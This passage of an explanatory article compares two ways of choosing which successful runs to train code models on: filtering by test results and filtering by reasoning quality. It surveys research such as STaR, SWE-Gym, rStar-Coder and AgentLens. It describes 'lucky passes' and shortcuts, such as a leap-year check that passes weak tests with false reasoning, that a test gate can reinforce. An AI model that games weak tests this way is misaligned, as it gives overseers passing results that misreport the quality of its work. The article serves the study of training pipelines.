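# Choosing Which Successful Runs to Train a Code Model On: Test Results or Quality of Reasoning

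## How code models are trained on their own successful runs

A code model is a large language model that writes and edits computer programs. It first learns from a very large body of text and code. Developers then train it further on worked attempts at programming tasks, many of which language models now write. One complete attempt is a *run*, which papers often call a "trajectory". A run consists of the reasoning the model writes before or between its actions (the *reasoning trace*), any commands it issues, their output, and the final code.

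Because not every run is worth imitating, developers usually keep only the runs whose final code passes a set of tests. This rule is the *test gate*. According to *FailForge* (2026), a paper on training code agents, most existing pipelines use it. The tests check only the final code, which may pass because of careful work or a lucky guess, but the model learns from the whole run, including the reasoning.

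### The loop

The procedure starts with a set of tasks that have tests. The model attempts each task several times, with some randomness in its choice of words so that the runs differ. Repeated attempts help because a model that usually fails a task may still solve it occasionally. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested OpenAI's early code model Codex on 164 hand-written Python problems. It solved 28.8% of them with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with 100.

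A program then executes each run's final code against the tests. Chen and colleagues counted a sample as correct if it passed a set of unit tests, small checks that call the code on a chosen input and compare the result with the expected one. Passing shows only that the code is correct on the inputs tested, and their problems had an average of 7.7 tests each.

Runs that pass go into the training set. Easy tasks produce many more passes than hard ones, so developers sometimes cap the number per task. For example, Singh, Co-Reyes and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond Human Data*, sampled 64 solutions to each programming problem and kept at most ten.

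Fine-tuning then adjusts the model's weights to make it more likely to write the kept runs again, token by token (a token is a word or a piece of one). The loss covers every token the model wrote, including reasoning, commands and code. It excludes text from elsewhere, such as tool output, and *Step Rejection Fine-Tuning* (Slinko, Zavidnyi and colleagues, 2026) describes masking this output as routine. *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) describes a recent version of the full procedure, in which a run is eligible only if its final program passes, and the loss then sums over every recorded action, given the history before it.

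The updated model then generates new runs, and the cycle repeats. Singh and colleagues restart from the original model's weights in each round of fine-tuning to limit drift, while *Think, Prune, Train, Improve* (Costello, Guo and colleagues, 2025) continues from the latest weights. Extra rounds have had mixed results on code. Singh and colleagues got most of their gain on APPS, a set of programming problems, from the first round, and a second round made results worse. They suspect overfitting, since they had only 2,342 training problems. Costello and colleagues raised the score of Google's Gemma2-9B on competition problems from 5.1% to 7.3%, 7.6% and then 7.9% over three rounds. Most of that gain also came from the first round, and I would not rely on the later gains because the test had only 140 problems.

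Skipping the selection step can make a model much worse. In an experiment in *daVinci-Agency* (2026), the model GLM-4.6 averaged 0.405 across several benchmarks before training, 0.205 after fine-tuning on its own unfiltered runs, and 0.421 after fine-tuning on filtered ones. According to the paper, the filter keeps valid reasoning, so these figures support selecting runs by some method, but not by test results in particular.

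### The objective

Write $x$ for a task, $\tau$ for a run, and $R(x,\tau)$ for the pass indicator, which is 1 if the code passes and 0 if it fails. Let $p_\theta(\tau\mid x)$ be the probability that a model with weights $\theta$ produces the run, and let $\theta_0$ be the weights that produced the training runs. Fine-tuning on the passing runs maximises

$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\theta_0}(\cdot\mid x)}\big[R(x,\tau)\,\log p_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big].$$

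The log-probability is a sum over the tokens in the run, so the single number $R$ multiplies all of them alike. (Tool output adds terms that don't depend on $\theta$, and these vanish on differentiation.)

Reinforcement learning with a pass/fail reward maximises something that looks different, the pass rate itself: $\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}[R(x,\tau)]$. But at the sampling model the two gradients agree:

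$$\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\sum_\tau R(x,\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\, p_\theta(\tau\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_\theta}\big[R(x,\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big]$$

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta)\big|_{\theta_0}=\mathbb{E}_{x}\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim p_{\theta_0}}\big[R(x,\tau)\,\nabla_\theta\log p_\theta(\tau\mid x)\big]\big|_{\theta_0}=\nabla_\theta\,\rho(\theta)\big|_{\theta_0}$$

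The first line uses $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$. The second line holds because the runs in $J$ come from the fixed weights $\theta_0$, so only the logarithm is differentiated.

Russo (2026), in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement*, proves the version that matches practice, where the average runs over kept runs only. The gradient then has the same direction and is larger by a factor of one over the pass rate. (A cap on runs per task changes the weighting between tasks, so the match is no longer exact.) Russo also shows where the equivalence stops. After the first update the model has moved away from the one that wrote the runs, and further steps pull it towards a fixed target, namely the old model's own distribution of runs, restricted to those that passed:

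$$p_{\theta_0}(\tau\mid x,\ \text{pass})=\frac{R(x,\tau)\;p_{\theta_0}(\tau\mid x)}{\Pr_{\theta_0}(\text{pass}\mid x)}.$$

On a given task, every passing run gains by the same factor, whatever its reasoning was like.

Russo uses a toy case to show how much the gain from training on successful runs depends on differences in pass rate. A model picks equally often between an option that succeeds 49.5% of the time and one that succeeds 50.5% of the time. Imitating its successes perfectly raises its overall success rate from 50% to 50.005%. If good and bad reasoning pass the tests almost equally often, training only on runs that pass moves the model almost no closer to good reasoning.

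The method can still perform well in practice. Xiong, Yao and colleagues (2025) found in *A Minimalist Approach to LLM Reasoning* that training only on positively rewarded samples was competitive with PPO and GRPO, two standard reinforcement-learning algorithms.

### Where the method came from

The best-known precursor for language models is STaR, or "Self-Taught Reasoner" (Zelikman, Wu and colleagues, 2022). GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, wrote a short rationale before answering each question. The researchers kept the rationales that led to the right answer, fine-tuned the model on them and repeated the process. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, accuracy rose from 36.6% with worked examples in the prompt to 68.8% after this training.

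Zelikman and colleagues state their assumption that rationales leading to correct answers are better than those leading to wrong ones. They had some evidence for this, since crowdworkers were 30% more likely to rank the later rationale above the earlier one on questions that the model got right both before and after training. But guessing on a five-way multiple-choice question is right a fifth of the time, and the paper's appendix collects correct answers with reasoning that the researchers "take issue with". In one recurring pattern, the model restates what the question requires and asserts that the chosen answer has that property without explaining why. Sampling with more randomness produced more right answers from wrong reasoning, and training on those hurt generalisation. In their conclusion, they call filtering out bad reasoning an "open problem" in settings where guessing often works.

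In STaR, the researchers also used questions the model failed. They gave it the correct answer as a hint, asked for a rationale leading to that answer, and trained the model on the rationale as though there had been no hint. When Singh and colleagues later tried this, they saw a substantial increase in solutions with a correct answer but incorrect reasoning.

The name "rejection-sampling fine-tuning", now also used for filtering code models' runs by test results before training, comes from Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*. They sampled up to 100 solutions per school mathematics problem and dropped those with wrong answers or wrong calculations, so their method checked part of the reasoning as well as the result. They then kept only one solution for each distinct list of equations. With 100 samples per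 problem, LLaMA-7B's accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7%.

Singh and colleagues applied the loop to larger models and to code under the name ReST-EM. With test results as the reward, two of Google's PaLM 2 models gained 5.6 and 6.4 points on APPS. Their prompts used step-by-step solutions as examples for mathematics but plain programs for code, so the tests checked nearly everything the model trained on for code. This is no longer typical. In *Training Software Engineering Agents and Verifiers with SWE-Gym* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2024), successful runs averaged about 19 turns and 19,000 tokens, and a single pass/fail verdict covered each entire run.

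### Whose runs

In *self-training*, a model learns from a selected set of its own runs. In *distillation*, a student model learns from the runs of another, usually stronger, model. The filter that selects runs and the loss can be identical in both, and *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) covers them with one formula in which the source of the runs is a variable. The terminology doesn't reliably distinguish them either. *SWE-smith* (2025) uses "rejection sampling fine-tuning" for training a student on a strong model's passing runs, and *Marathoner* (2026) uses nearly the same phrase for training on 40,820 passing runs by the model Kimi K3.

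Whether the runs come from the model being trained or from a teacher matters a great deal when interpreting experiments. The gradient argument above holds only if they come from the model being trained. A student trained on a teacher's runs may improve because the teacher is better, regardless of how the runs were chosen.

Pan and colleagues fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on 491 passing runs by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its *resolved rate*, the share of benchmark tasks on which the final code passes held-out tests, rose from 3.0% to 15.3% on SWE-Bench Lite, a set of real software issues. When they added 868 passing runs sampled from the fine-tuned model itself, the resolved rate dropped to 8.7%. With a different agent framework, which leads the model through fixed stages, they report that training on the model's own runs helped, and the resolved rate reached 19.7%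 on the same benchmark.

The source of the runs can make little difference on easier material. Costello and colleagues trained Gemma2-2B on 2,000 correct solutions to school mathematics problems. The model scored 52.5% when trained on its own solutions and 54.0% when trained on those of the larger Gemma2-9B. At 4,000 solutions, its own solutions gave 54.8% and the larger model's gave 53.1%. I don't think either paper settles which source is better in general, but they do show that a finding about a teacher's runs needs separate confirmation before anyone applies it to self-training.

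### A leap-year function

Suppose the task is to write a function that returns True for leap years. A year is a leap year if it is divisible by 4, except that a century year must also be divisible by 400. So 2000 was a leap year and 1900 wasn't. The test suite checks 2000, 2023 and 2024.

In one run, the trace works out the correct rule and the model writes

`year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)`

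which passes. In another, the trace contains only "leap years come every four years", and the code is `year % 4 == 0`. This also passes, because no test uses 1900. It is a *false pass*: wrong code that the tests accept. In a third run the trace contains the claim that century years are never leap years, but the model then writes the standard line of code from memory, exactly as in the first run. The code is right, and it contradicts the reasoning above it, since it returns True for 2000.

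The first is a *sound run*, meaning its reasoning supports its final code. The other two are *lucky runs*, meaning their code passes the tests although their reasoning doesn't support it. Reasoning must do more than agree with the code to support it. The rule "every four years" leads to `year % 4 == 0`, but the rule is false, so it gives no reason to think the code is correct.

The successful runs don't include any in which the reasoning is right but the code fails. For example, a model can work out the correct leap-year rule but then write `year % 400 != 0` instead of `year % 400 == 0`. That code fails because it returns False for 2000.

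| | Reasoning sound | Reasoning unsound |
|---|---|---|
| **Code right** | Correct rule, correct code: passes | "Centuries are never leap years", correct code from memory: passes |
| **Code wrong** | Correct rule, slip in the last condition: fails on 2000 | "Every four years", checks only divisibility by 4: passes, but would fail on 1900 |

The test gate can separate the rows of this table if the tests are good enough. For example, adding 1900 to the suite makes the divisible-by-4 code fail, as it should. But no added test can separate the two cells in the top row, because they contain the same code. The gate also discards the run with the slip, even though its reasoning was fine.

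In an invented example, 48 of 100 runs are sound, 24 check only divisibility by 4, 8 have correct code but make the false claim about centuries, and 20 fail. Training that fits the target perfectly divides each passing share by 0.8, so the mix becomes 60%, 30% and 10%, and the model checks only divisibility by 4 more often than before. If the test suite includes 1900, only 56 runs pass. Training then eliminates the wrong code, and the mix becomes about 86% sound runs and 14% correct code with the false claim, nearly double the original 8%.

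This is only one task, and a real training set has thousands. A false belief that does no harm here may break the code on other tasks, and the gate will then discard those runs. How often that happens depends on the kind of work. Zelikman and colleagues observed that wrong working in their addition problems was extremely likely to give a wrong answer, but this was often not true of multiple-choice questions.

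Some researchers think that test results are enough for choosing runs, and that better tests would fix the problems. Others would choose runs by the quality of their reasoning, and a third group would also keep all or part of the failed runs. They disagree on four questions: what passing a test shows about the code and the reasoning behind it, whether better-reasoned runs train a better coding model, what a model learns from the reasoning in runs that passed, and whether anyone can measure the quality of reasoning well enough to select runs by it.

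## The case for selecting by test results alone

A run with sound reasoning should produce working code more often than a run with unsound reasoning. If so, keeping only the runs that pass the tests raises the share with sound reasoning, even though some pass by luck, and nobody has to read the traces.

Tests also have practical advantages over people or models that rate traces. The same code nearly always gets the same verdict, and the verdict doesn't depend on how convincing the reasoning sounds, whereas a rater may accept a fluent explanation that is wrong. Once the tests run, each verdict takes only computing time. Pan and colleagues spent about 200 hours of human work, or about five minutes per task, and 10,000 hours of processor time getting the tests to run for the 2,438 tasks in SWE-Gym, their training environment. The tests came from open-source projects. A task has 761 of them on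 average, ten of which fail until someone fixes the issue.

### What the pipelines keep

The simplest rule is to keep every run that passes the tests. Pan and colleagues used it for their GPT-4o and Claude runs, and *SWE-smith* describes a set-up that draws heavily on theirs.

Other pipelines select by more than test results. Pan and colleagues trained models on the models' own runs in the framework with fixed stages, sampling 30 runs per task on 230 easier tasks. They kept at most two passing runs per task and preferred those with the fewest rounds of model responses. That preference is a crude process score, since it depends on how the model got to the code. Capping the runs did slightly better than keeping everything. Over two rounds of training, the resolved rate on SWE-Bench Lite rose from 7.0% to 10.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 19.0% to 19.7% for the 32-billion-parameter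 model, a gain of two tasks out of 300 for the larger model.

Researchers at Microsoft Research Asia and two Chinese universities used more elaborate rules to build *rStar-Coder* (2025), a dataset of 418,000 competition problems with 580,000 worked solutions. The solutions are runs by QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from the Qwen team, so training on them is distillation. QwQ-32B attempted each human-written problem 16 times, and the researchers kept the attempts that passed every test. For the hardest problems, which it never solved, they kept all 16 attempts in the hope that some of the intermediate steps were right.

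A language model invented most of the problems, about 380,000, and these had no correct solution to test against. The researchers ran QwQ-32B's 16 programs for each problem on at least 50 inputs and accepted the programs if a majority gave identical outputs on all of them. They dropped a problem when fewer than 60% agreed, or 40% for harder problems, and kept only the fastest program for each remaining problem. To check this rule, they applied it to 64 problems with known solutions, where the majority output was right for 96.8% of 3,150 inputs. The rule would still accept a mistake that most of the 16 runs shared.

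Students trained on this dataset did well, with a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model improving from 17.4% to 57.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of recent competition problems. On 12 problems from the 2025 USA Computing Olympiad, it scored 16.15% and its teacher scored 15.62%, a difference of one correct attempt out of 192 (16 per problem). These gains don't show that tests are the best way to choose runs, because a strong teacher and a large set of hard problems could account for much of the improvement.

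*rStar-Coder* compared two ways of generating test inputs for 150,000 invented problems. One method controlled the size of the inputs, while the other simply asked GPT-4o for them and got mostly small ones. Student models trained on the resulting datasets scored 44.6% on LiveCodeBench with the first method and 42.9% with the second. This somewhat supports the view that better tests make better training sets, but the difference is small, and the inputs also influenced which problems stayed in each dataset.

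Costello and colleagues provide the clearest example of self-training with correctness as the only criterion. They trained on a fixed number of correct solutions and replaced the whole set in every round, so a growing dataset could not explain the gains. On school mathematics, Gemma2-2B improved from 41.9% to 57.6% over four rounds. It scored 52.5% when trained on 2,000 of its own correct solutions, compared with 45.5% when trained on 2,000 solutions written by people. However, the share of problems it solved at least once in 20 attempts barely changed after the first round (83.0% to 83.2%), so the later rounds made it more reliable on problems it could already solve.

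### Why the odds should improve

Suppose a share $s$ of a model's runs on a task has sound reasoning. These runs pass the tests at rate $\alpha$, and the others pass at rate $\beta$. Out of all runs, a share $s\alpha$ has sound reasoning and passes, and a share $(1-s)\beta$ has unsound reasoning and passes. The gate keeps both groups, so the new share $s'$ satisfies

$$\frac{s'}{1-s'}=\frac{s}{1-s}\cdot\frac{\alpha}{\beta}.$$

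Keeping only the runs that pass the tests multiplies the ratio of sound to lucky runs by $\alpha/\beta$, the pass rate of sound runs divided by that of lucky runs. If fine-tuning reproduces the kept mix exactly and the pass rates stay the same, each further round multiplies the ratio by $\alpha/\beta$ again.

Suppose 40% of runs have sound reasoning and pass the tests 80% of the time, while the other 60% pass 20% of the time. The odds that a run is sound start at 2 to 3. Sound runs are four times as likely to pass, so each round of selection multiplies those odds by 4. They become 8 to 3 (73% sound) after one round and 32 to 3 (91%) after two. The table shows the results for other pass rates, always starting from 40% sound.

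| | Pass rate, sound | Pass rate, unsound | Sound after one round | Sound after two rounds | Overall pass rate, start to end |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound reasoning passes more often | 80% | 20% | 73% | 91% | 44% to 75% |
| Same, with stricter tests | 80% | 10% | 84% | 98% | 38% to 78% |
| Equal pass rates | 80% | 80% | 40% | 40% | 80% to 80% |
| A shortcut passes more often | 80% | 95% | 36% | 32% | 89% to 90% |

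If a shortcut and sound reasoning pass equally often, the gate changes nothing, however many rounds the developers run. If the shortcut passes more often, the gate makes the model worse, which can easily happen on tasks with weak tests. In the leap-year example, a model is very unlikely to make a mistake writing `year % 4 == 0`, but it may well make one writing the full rule with its three conditions. If no test uses 1900, the wrong rule may pass more often than the right one.

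A developer who watches only the pass rate would miss this, because the pass rate rises in the last row too. Under these assumptions it can never fall. If $p$ is the pass rate of a type of run, the average after one round is $\mathbb{E}[p^2]/\mathbb{E}[p]$, which is at least $\mathbb{E}[p]$, so a rising pass rate is no evidence that the reasoning is improving.

The second row of the table shows why people who favour tests respond to lucky runs by asking for better tests. But stricter tests can't remove lucky runs whose code is correct. If these make up half of the 20% in the first row, even a perfect test suite would only lower the rate to 10%.

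The ratio also differs from task to task, and it is 1 on a task so easy that every run passes. The argument is strongest for tasks that are hard to get right by accident, and it depends on evidence that real training sets contain enough of them.

### Whether reasoning improves under a correctness reward

Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) give the best-known defence of this argument in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They studied GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, with a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. GRPO samples a group of answers to each question and gives each one an "advantage", which is its reward minus the group's average, divided by the group's standard deviation $\sigma$. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

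The theorem needs two assumptions. The group must be large enough for stable averages, with some right and some wrong answers in it, and correct reasoning must lead to correct answers more often than incorrect reasoning does ($\alpha>\beta$). The group's average reward is then $s\alpha+(1-s)\beta$, and subtracting it gives

$$\mathbb{E}[\text{advantage}\mid\text{sound}]=\frac{(1-s)(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma},\qquad \mathbb{E}[\text{advantage}\mid\text{unsound}]=\frac{-s(\alpha-\beta)}{\sigma}.$$

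The first is positive and the second negative, so on average training favours correct reasoning. With the numbers from the first row of the table, they are about +0.73 and −0.48. (GRPO pushes wrong answers down, whereas the test gate just discards them, but the direction is the same.)

The proof is short because the result follows almost directly from the assumption $\alpha>\beta$, the same condition as in the odds calculation. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that this assumption may not always hold. A base model can have biases that are wrong but happen to give the right answer, and training could reinforce them.

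Their experiments are more informative than the theorem. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the chance that at least one of K attempts has the right answer. They introduced CoT-Pass@K (CoT stands for chain of thought), which also requires the reasoning in that attempt to be correct. An 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model judged each trace several times, and the researchers checked some of its verdicts on the hardest problems by hand. They compared Qwen2.5-32B with a version trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. On the AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 competition problems, the original model caught up on Pass@K as K grew. The trained model stayed clearly ahead on CoT-Pass@K at every K up to 1,024, because the original model often reached right answers through flawed reasoning. The effect was weaker on two easier benchmarks, and a fifth benchmark, with many physics problems, showed no improvement.

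Wen and colleagues also repeated the training themselves to see when the reasoning improved. For each question, they tracked the share of correct answers that also had correct reasoning, which is the share of sound runs among those a correctness gate would keep. This share rose from the first steps and kept rising. But after 180 steps, the model was answering most of the easier training questions correctly nearly every time, while a substantial fraction of its responses still had flawed reasoning. Right and wrong reasoning then earn almost the same reward on those questions, so a correctness reward can do little more to improve the reasoning. Training that began in the situation in the table's first row had led to the one in the third.

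The study supports the claim about averages and also shows where the effect stops. It covers only mathematics and few trained models, and most of its evidence depends on the judge. Wen and colleagues acknowledge all three limitations.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) reported less favourable results in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-3B, with a correctness reward on 40 kinds of puzzle and measured two properties of its reasoning traces. "Causal importance" is whether the answer depends on the trace. To measure it, they cut the trace off after each token, made the model answer immediately, and compared the probability of its final answer at that point with the probability after the full trace. If the probability is the same throughout, the answer was fixed before the model wrote any reasoning. "Sufficiency"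 is whether the trace is enough to work out the answer. To measure this, they deleted the answer from the trace and had GPT-4o-mini guess it with and without the question. The trace is sufficient if the two guesses agree.

Causal importance fell during training on 19 of the 40 tasks, and sufficiency fell on 17. Both rose reliably only where accuracy rose by more than 50 points. On the tasks where both ended low, a model trained to answer without reasoning improved about as much as one trained with it, or more. On a matrix-manipulation task, for example, accuracy could rise while the reasoning traces shrank to vague plans.

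These results don't contradict those of Wen and colleagues, because neither score measures whether the reasoning is correct. A model that already knows the answer to an easy puzzle may still write a correct explanation of it. The fall in sufficiency is more worrying, because a trace can't support an answer if it is too vague to produce one. Some traces may score badly, though, only because they refer back to numbers in the question.

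The two papers agree that the state of the model before training matters. Yu and colleagues found that tasks with sufficient traces at the start tended to have them at the end (a rank correlation of 0.62), and that brief fine-tuning on good traces beforehand raised both scores. Wen and colleagues discuss DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which the company DeepSeek trained from a base model with correctness rewards. It scored well but wrote text that was hard to read and mixed languages. They think the base model's reasoning was not good enough for training with correctness rewards alone, and that this is why DeepSeek first trained its successor, DeepSeek-R1, on some example data.

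Yu and colleagues also repaired the traces by adding the two scores to the reward, and accuracy then matched that of ordinary training. This is a reason to reward readable reasoning if readability is a goal, but it also suggests that the correctness reward was already enough for anyone who only wants correct answers, at least on these puzzles.

### Program repair with NExT

Ni, Allamanis and colleagues (2024) tested the claim more directly for code in an older experiment, *NExT*. They trained Google's PaLM 2-L on its own runs to repair faulty Python functions. The prompt contained the task, the faulty code, its tests and a record of what the code did when it ran, with variable values written as comments beside each line. The model first wrote a rationale explaining the fault, then the repaired code. They used the usual loop, keeping a rationale if its repair passed all the tests and restarting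 from the original model in each round.

The share of programs repaired rose by 26.1 percentage points on one benchmark and 14.3 on another. The rationales also improved, although Ni and colleagues acknowledge that their filter ignores rationale quality. Only around 30% of the rationales sampled before training explained the errors correctly, and human raters judged those produced after training to be much better. The researchers also gave the rationales to smaller models, which solved more of the tasks with them. This check resembles the sufficiency score, and its result favours the test gate.

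Ni and colleagues trained only on problems that the original model usually failed, which probably helped. They did this to save computation and because it raised accuracy, but unsound reasoning is also least likely to pass the tests on hard problems, so the ratio $\alpha/\beta$ should be higher there.

The *NExT* experiment has two weaknesses as support for selecting by test results alone. First, the tests that decided which rationales to keep also appeared in the model's prompt, so a repair could pass by fitting those cases. Second, an earlier self-training method that used no rationales reached comparable accuracy, though with less varied solutions. Reasoning and repairs both improved in *NExT*, but this comparison gives no sign that the better reasoning caused the better repairs.

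### Whether one verdict per run is enough

Another objection to selecting by test results is that a single pass or fail gives too little information about a long run. A model may take twenty steps, and the result doesn't show which of them helped. One alternative is to score every step, which is called "process supervision", but this takes a lot of human effort.

Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, argue that outcomes contain nearly as much information as step scores. In their set-up each step has a reward, and the learner sees either every reward or only the total for the run. With totals alone, the learner can fit a model of the step rewards whose sums match the totals, fill in the missing scores, and use any method designed for process supervision. Let $H$ be the number of steps and $N$ the number of runs, and let $C$ measure how much more often a new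 policy could reach any given situation and action than the policy that produced the data. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the error in the estimated value of a policy is at most on the order of

$$H^{3/2}\sqrt{\frac{C\,\log(|\mathcal{R}|/\delta)}{N}},$$

where $|\mathcal{R}|$ is the number of candidate reward models.

Jia and colleagues show that $C$ only needs to measure how well the data covers individual steps. This is surprising because the learner might be expected to need data that covers whole runs, and the number of possible runs can grow exponentially with their length. Errors in the fitted rewards could cancel within a run if the rewards are too high early on and too low later. But many different runs pass through the same situation, and the errors before it would have to cancel the errors after it in all of them. So if the totals fit well, few large errors can remain hidden.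 In exchange, the bound includes a factor that is polynomial in $H$, and the learner needs eight times as many runs to keep the same bound when runs become twice as long.

A developer can also use outcomes to score individual steps. From any point in a run, the developer can have a model finish the task many times and record how often it succeeds. How much a step changes the expected success rate is a valid reward for that step. For code, tests could therefore supply step-level feedback without anyone reading the steps.

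There are good reasons not to apply the theorem directly to the test gate. The total in this theory is the sum of the step rewards, so a bad step lowers it even if the final result is fine, whereas a test verdict gives a lucky run and a sound run the same score of 1. A developer can fit the theory to tests by giving the whole reward to the final code, but the theorem then covers only learning to pass tests, not learning to reason soundly.

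The coverage condition is also hard to meet for language models. If each token is a step, the situation before it is all the text so far, and two different runs almost never share the same situation. Jia and colleagues note that covering steps then amounts to covering whole runs, the requirement they had hoped to avoid.

The result also concerns learning from a fixed set of runs. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025), which shares all three of the earlier paper's authors, studies learners that collect new runs as they go. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from outcomes under fairly general conditions. But it also presents a two-step problem in which learning from outcomes takes a number of runs exponential in $d$, the dimension of the reward function, while learning from step rewards takes a number that grows only with $d^2$.

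Both papers analyse algorithms that assign credit to individual steps. The test gate does not do this, and it discards the failed runs, which those algorithms would use.

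## The case for selecting by quality of reasoning

Fine-tuning trains a model to imitate the whole run, so it learns the bad habits and false claims in passing runs along with the fixes. It can learn to repeat failing commands from a run that tried one six times before changing approach, or to stop without running its code from a run that ended right after an edit. People who favor selecting by quality of reasoning usually want the code to pass too, but they also want to check how the model got there.

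*AGENTLENS* (Sahoo, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) describes pass-rate filtering as a coarse proxy for the quality of a demonstration. In one run from the paper, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 had to make a one-line change to Django, a framework for building websites. It made the correct edit at step 6 and ran the tests successfully at step 43. It then spent another 57 steps exploring, often rereading the same directories, and used 2.6 million tokens in total. Pass-rate filtering keeps this run, although more than half of the steps a student model would learn from are pointless.

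The argument holds only if passing runs contain enough bad work to matter and imitating that work makes the student worse. Imitation may not always do harm, because a run in which the model makes a mistake, notices it and recovers may teach the student to recover.

### Right answers with wrong steps in school mathematics

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind made an early comparison in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022). They trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with whole-number answers. They measured the share of problems with a wrong final answer and also the "trace error", the share of right answers reached with at least one wrong step. Trace error is roughly the share of lucky runs among those that a correctness filter would keep. Human annotators estimated it by checking 200 solutions with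 right answers from each model.

In the outcome-based method, the researchers had the model attempt each problem 96 times and trained it on its solutions with correct answers, much as in STaR. In the simplest process-based method, they trained it on the step-by-step solutions people wrote for GSM8K.

Other versions used a reward model, a second model that scores solutions. An outcome reward model learns to predict from the steps so far whether the final answer will be right. A process reward model learns from human labels to predict whether the steps so far are correct. To provide those labels, annotators marked the first major mistake, if any, in 1,560 solutions. The researchers used these models to choose what to train on and to select among 96 attempts at test time.

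| Training data | Choice among attempts at test time | Wrong final answers | Right answers with a wrong step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% (7.9–31.7%) |
| People's solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% (4.8–18.0%) |
| Own solutions with right answers | Outcome reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% (2.1–22.8%) |
| Own solutions that the outcome reward model scored highest | Outcome reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% (2.6–8.4%) |
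| People's solutions, then own steps that the process reward model scored highest | Process reward model | 12.9% | 3.8% (0.5–7.1%) |

The lower number in each bracket includes only errors that both annotators marked, and the higher number includes errors that either marked. The ranges are wide and many overlap, so the exact differences aren't reliable.

With majority voting, a model trained on its own solutions that reached the right answer had nearly the same final-answer error as one trained on people's solutions, but more of its solutions with right answers contained a wrong step. When training started from the base model, Uesato and colleagues did not carry solutions over from one round to the next, because the early ones had many wrong steps that they did not want the model to imitate.

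Choosing solutions by reward-model score instead of by final answer reduced trace error from 12.4% to 5.5%. The researchers also changed how many solutions they kept, from every correct one to the single best one per problem. Although the reward model had learned only from whether final answers were right, its predictions agreed more closely with people's judgements of the steps than with the correctness of the answers. So a developer may be able to get a usable score for reasoning steps from outcomes alone, although the researchers warn that this could be specific to GSM8K.

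The result carries over to code only in part. A GSM8K solution ends in one number, which wrong steps can reach by accident, whereas a program usually has to work on several inputs. The solutions also contain no file edits or test runs, so they have no equivalent of a blind retry or an unverified edit. The comparison with human-written solutions changes who wrote the training data as well as the selection method.

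The case for selecting by reasoning also depends on what the model is for. Uesato and colleagues give the example of education, where students read the steps and wrong ones do harm. A developer who only wants working code would look at the final answers, and on those the outcome-based method did almost as well with less labelling.

### How AgentLens rates a run

AgentLens, by researchers at Microsoft and the University of Illinois, deals directly with code. The researchers collected 2,614 runs by eight models on 60 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of real software issues. All the models worked through OpenHands, an open-source framework for coding agents. The method needs at least five passing runs per task, and 47 of the tasks had that many. Those 47 tasks have 1,815 runs, of which 1,136 passed.

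Fixed rules first label each step as exploration (searching and reading), implementation (editing source files), verification (running tests or rereading an edited file) or orchestration (bookkeeping and thinking). The label depends on what came before, so opening a test file counts as exploration before the first edit and can count as verification after it. To check the rules, Sahoo and colleagues had five software engineers and two language models label 200 steps. The rules matched the consensus 93.8% of the time.

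The next stage merges several passing runs on the same task into a reference. Runs that begin with equivalent steps share a path, which branches where they diverge, so the reference can contain several ways of solving the task. Two steps count as equivalent if, for example, they edit the same function or read overlapping parts of a file. The reference used to assess a run never includes that run.

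The program then compares the run with the reference and gives it a score out of 100. With each quantity rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, the score is

$$q=25\,C+25\,H+18\,S+12\,W+10\,A+10\,O.$$

- $C$ is the share of steps on the best-matching path that the run covers.
- $H$ is coherence, which measures whether the run moves forward through the stages.
- $S$ is the share of the reference's stages that the run matches at least once.
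- $W$ measures how closely the order of stages resembles the reference.
- $A$ measures how well the individual steps match, partly taking order into account.
- $O$ is 1 if the run passed the tests and 0 if it failed.

Coherence is the only one of these that depends on neither the reference nor the tests. Leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, it is

$$H=\frac{f}{f+b}\left(1-\frac{r}{T}\right),$$

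where $f$ counts forward moves, such as going from exploration to implementation, and $b$ counts backward moves. $T$ is the total number of transitions between steps, and $r$ is the number of blind retries. Suppose a run has 12 transitions: six forward, two backward and four within a stage. If it also has four blind retries, coherence is $\tfrac{6}{8}\times\tfrac{8}{12}=0.5$.

A passing run is "Ideal" if it scores at least 70, "Solid" if it scores from 47 up to 70, and a "Lucky Pass" if it scores below 47. Every passing run gets ten points for passing, so a Lucky Pass has earned fewer than 37 of the other 90.

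### What AgentLens found

Of the 1,136 passing runs, 229 were Ideal (20.2%), 785 were Solid (69.1%) and 122 were Lucky Passes (10.7%). The researchers then sorted the Lucky Passes into five categories, again by fixed rules.

| Category | Runs | What happened | Average steps | Average wasted steps | Runs with no verification |
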